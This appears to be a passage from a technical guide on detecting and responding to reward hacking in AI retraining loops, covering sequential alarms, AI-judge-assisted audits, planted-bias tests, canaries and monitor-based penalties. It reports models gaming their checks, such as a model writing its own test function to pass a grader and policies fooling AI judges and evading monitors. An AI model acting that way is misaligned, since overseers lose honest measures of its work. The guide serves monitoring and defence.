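If the operator sets the error rate at 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks and however long the loop runs. The guarantee doesn't assume a normal distribution, and it holds even if the failure rate drifts from round to round. When Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on distorted images of handwritten digits, only shifting the digit sideways or up and down consistently set off the alarm. That distortion also reduced the model's accuracy the most, although it looks the least harmful to a person.

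Step 3 is the weak point for a retraining loop, because an average over all rounds responds slowly after a long healthy period. If the failure rate jumps from 20% to 40% after 50 good weeks, the true average takes another 17 weeks to pass even 25%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test every round and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The lifetime guarantee then becomes a limit on how often false alarms occur. If each test has an error rate of 1%, false alarms come at least 100 rounds apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops this approach and shows that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

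These tests need trusted labels, which are scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch them by adding an AI judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is

failure rate = judge's rate on unaudited replies + (auditors' rate − judge's rate) on audited replies

Suppose the judge fails 10% of 10,000 unaudited replies. It also fails 9% of the 200 audited replies, while the auditors fail 20% of them. The estimated failure rate is 10 + (20 − 9), or 21%. If the auditors also failed every audited reply that the judge failed, this estimate is about as precise as one from 320 audits without the judge.

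The estimate is correct on average even if the policy has learned to fool the judge, because the audited replies show how far off the judge's scores are. If the policy has thoroughly fooled the judge, using the judge no longer reduces the number of labels needed. The method therefore suits this problem better than monitoring schemes that use no labels and must assume that the model's own confidence is well calibrated.

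### Testing the alarm on a planted bias

When an alarm stays silent, an operator can't tell whether the loop is healthy or the alarm is broken. The operator can find out by causing some exploitation on purpose, using a method based on Wang, Hao and colleagues' planted biases. The operator copies the policy and the evaluator into a side run that no user will see, and adds a bonus to the score whenever a reply contains some harmless feature, such as an unusual word. The score without the bonus serves as the gold reference, and the alarm receives only the data it would have in production.

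Before the run, the operator writes down the rules for dating onset and the fall in quality, because deciding afterwards makes it too easy to choose dates that make the alarm look better than it is. Wang, Hao and colleagues also had five people who didn't know the details of each run check whether the shortcut had become visible around the dates their rule produced. After each run, the operator records how many rounds before the fall in quality the alarm came, or that it never came. For the weekly assistant, an alarm less than one full round ahead counts as late. An alarm that comes before the planted feature has begun to spread counts as a false alarm.

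The planted features should differ in how often the untrained policy produces them, since common ones tend to take over quickly and rare ones slowly or never. If the policy never discovers the bonus, the run does not count as a miss, because there was nothing to detect. Rewarding a harmless feature may still produce a harmful policy, as the self-praise runs showed, so the operator should delete the side run's policy afterwards and keep its outputs out of all training data.

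Clean controls, which are side runs with the same settings and no bonus, measure the false alarm rate, but few teams will run enough of them to estimate it precisely. If ten clean runs produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 26% of runs. If false alarms occur once in 338 rounds, a team would need about seventeen clean runs of twenty rounds each to expect one. The detection rate is also uncertain when there are few planted runs. An alarm that catches all eight planted biases may have a true detection rate as low as 69%. The operator can supplement the clean controls by replaying archived outputs from rounds that audits have cleared, which takes no new training.

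### How an indicator loses its value

Any indicator loses value if developers train on it or use it to choose versions, just as audits and ensemble disagreement do.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows with an exact calculation that selection alone can lead to poor outputs. In the example, a model has five possible outputs. The evaluator ranks the three common ones correctly but gives its highest scores to two rare, poor ones. The model produces several candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The table applies Wahi's formula to different numbers of candidates.

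| Candidates | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The model never changes, but choosing from eight candidates more than doubles the quality, while choosing from a hundred leaves it slightly below where it started. For a single round, picking the best of ten checkpoints seems to be at the safe end of this table, but the effects of selection can accumulate from week to week because the next round's candidates all descend from the winner.

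Wahi's paper contains no new experiments with language models, so the table shows what can happen but not how often. It does cite a production case in which a system repeatedly revised a model's instructions to satisfy an AI judge. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

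Even an alarm that only blocks bad releases becomes less useful if the operator keeps retraining until a version passes. Suppose every version exploits the evaluator, the alarm catches 90% of such versions, and the operator retrains with a new random seed each time the alarm goes off. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A version that passes after others have failed therefore needs a fresh audit, and two or three failures in a row are a reason to stop and look for the cause.

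The operator should keep at least one measurement out of both training and selection. For the weekly assistant, this could be 50 extra audits a week that nobody reads until the end of the month, when they form a sample of 200. The sample arrives too late to stop a release, but the operator can use it to check the other alarms. If it shows a decline and the weekly alarms have not gone off, the policy has probably learned to satisfy whatever those alarms measure.

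Wahi distinguishes between using new prompts and using a new judge to make such a sample independent. New prompts graded by the same biased judge will reveal a model that has memorised the old prompts, but not one that exploits the judge. A new judge grading the old prompts will reveal exploitation of the old judge, but not memorisation. The monthly sample should therefore use both new prompts and auditors who do not grade the weekly samples.

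Wahi also recommends canaries, which are test items with a deliberately wrong answer marked as correct. A model that works out its own answers will fail them, so a pass suggests that the model has gained access to the answer key. A pass could also result from coincidence or a scoring fault, so it should prompt an investigation rather than count as proof. Canary results belong in a separate report, because including them in the main score would reward the model for wrong answers.

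### Responding in order of cost

How much an alarm proves depends on how common exploitation is. Suppose it begins in one round in fifty, and the alarm catches it 90% of the time and goes off in 1% of healthy rounds. After an alarm, the chance that exploitation has begun is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.65

That justifies a delay but not discarding months of training. The audit of 60 replies from the reward model's top confidence band, described earlier, can serve as a second check. It detects a serious fault 93% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If its errors are independent of the first alarm's, finding a problem raises the probability of a serious fault above 99%, and finding none lowers it to about 11%.

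| Response | Cost to the weekly assistant | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit more | A day or two of auditors' time | After any alarm |
| Hold the release | Users keep last week's version | If the cause is still unknown on release day |
| Roll back | One day, and the gains since the restored version | If audits confirm that a released version is worse |
| Repair the reward | Days or weeks of work, and a new side run | Once the operator knows what the evaluator overrates |
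| Restart from an earlier model | Everything that training has added since | If the policy stays damaged after the repair |

The extra audits should start by checking the measurement. A changed scoring script or a new mix of requests can set off an alarm, and neither is a reason to roll back the model. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* similarly advises hospitals to find the root cause before deciding whether a correction is needed and which one.

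An operator who rolls back the model has to choose a version, and the previous one may already have the fault, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o. A CUSUM chart provides an estimate of when the change began, which Bourazas places immediately after the sum was last at zero. In the invented history that is week 4, so the operator should restore the version from week 3, although the alarm came in week 11. The estimate can be wrong by several rounds, so a quick audit of the restored version is worthwhile.

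### Penalising exploits or discarding them

The best repair is to remove the flaw from the evaluator. Until developers can do that, they can use a monitor to find outputs that exploit the flaw, then either reduce the reward for those outputs or discard them from training. Experiments with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, compared the two approaches on 992 programming problems. The grader called a test function by name, so the model could pass by writing its own function with the same name. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 training steps without a monitor, 79% of its answers to new problems passed only the tests it had written.

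The researchers trained three copies of the model with each combination of monitor and response. For each combination, the table gives the number of copies in which the exploit became established.

| Monitor | Penalise | Discard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Probe of internal activity, about 80% accurate | 0 | 1 |
| AI judge, about 50% accurate | 0 | 2 |

Three runs per cell is a small sample, but there is a good reason for penalties to work better than discarding. Discarding an exploit doesn't make the model less likely to repeat it, and any exploit the monitor misses still earns the full reward. Cursor's invalid tool calls spread for a similar reason. Discarding can also become less effective as training continues. In one run the monitor rejected more than half of the outputs, so the few exploits it missed had much more influence on what the model learned.

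A penalty can still be too small. In these experiments a successful answer earned 3.5 points. An honest failure earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and so did an exploit that the monitor caught. The researchers also tried a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. With that monitor, an exploit earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than an honest failure. On problems the model couldn't solve, cheating still paid, and the exploit took hold in one of the three runs. If a detected exploit had cost the model half a point instead, the average would have been −0.1.

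Heavier penalties do more harm when the monitor wrongly flags an honest answer. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. The AI judge caught 85–95% of exploits but also flagged many honest answers, and it noticeably reduced what the models learned under either approach. An operator with an inaccurate monitor therefore has to choose between a higher risk of exploitation and slower progress.

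Once a monitor becomes part of training, the operator needs a different one for the alarm. In the runs where the exploit took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the AI judge was wrong about most of the longest ones. These runs were too few to establish that the models had learned to evade their monitors.

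### Restarting

Fixing the reward doesn't necessarily fix the policy. Wolf and colleagues' over-optimised policies never recovered, and Beigi and colleagues' policy resumed cheating within 22 steps when the old flaw returned. The operator can test for this in a side run by training both the current policy and the last healthy version on the repaired reward for a few rounds. If the current policy's gold scores stay lower, restarting from the healthy version is worth the lost training. The operator should also remove the damaged versions' outputs from the training data, because later versions may relearn the exploit by imitating them, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

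After any repair, the alarm should be more sensitive for a while in case the repair has failed. A simple way to do this, described in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, is to restart the running sum at half its limit instead of at zero. For a two-sided chart with a limit of 5, this shortens the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 rounds to 6.4. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, going from one in 465 rounds to one in 430.
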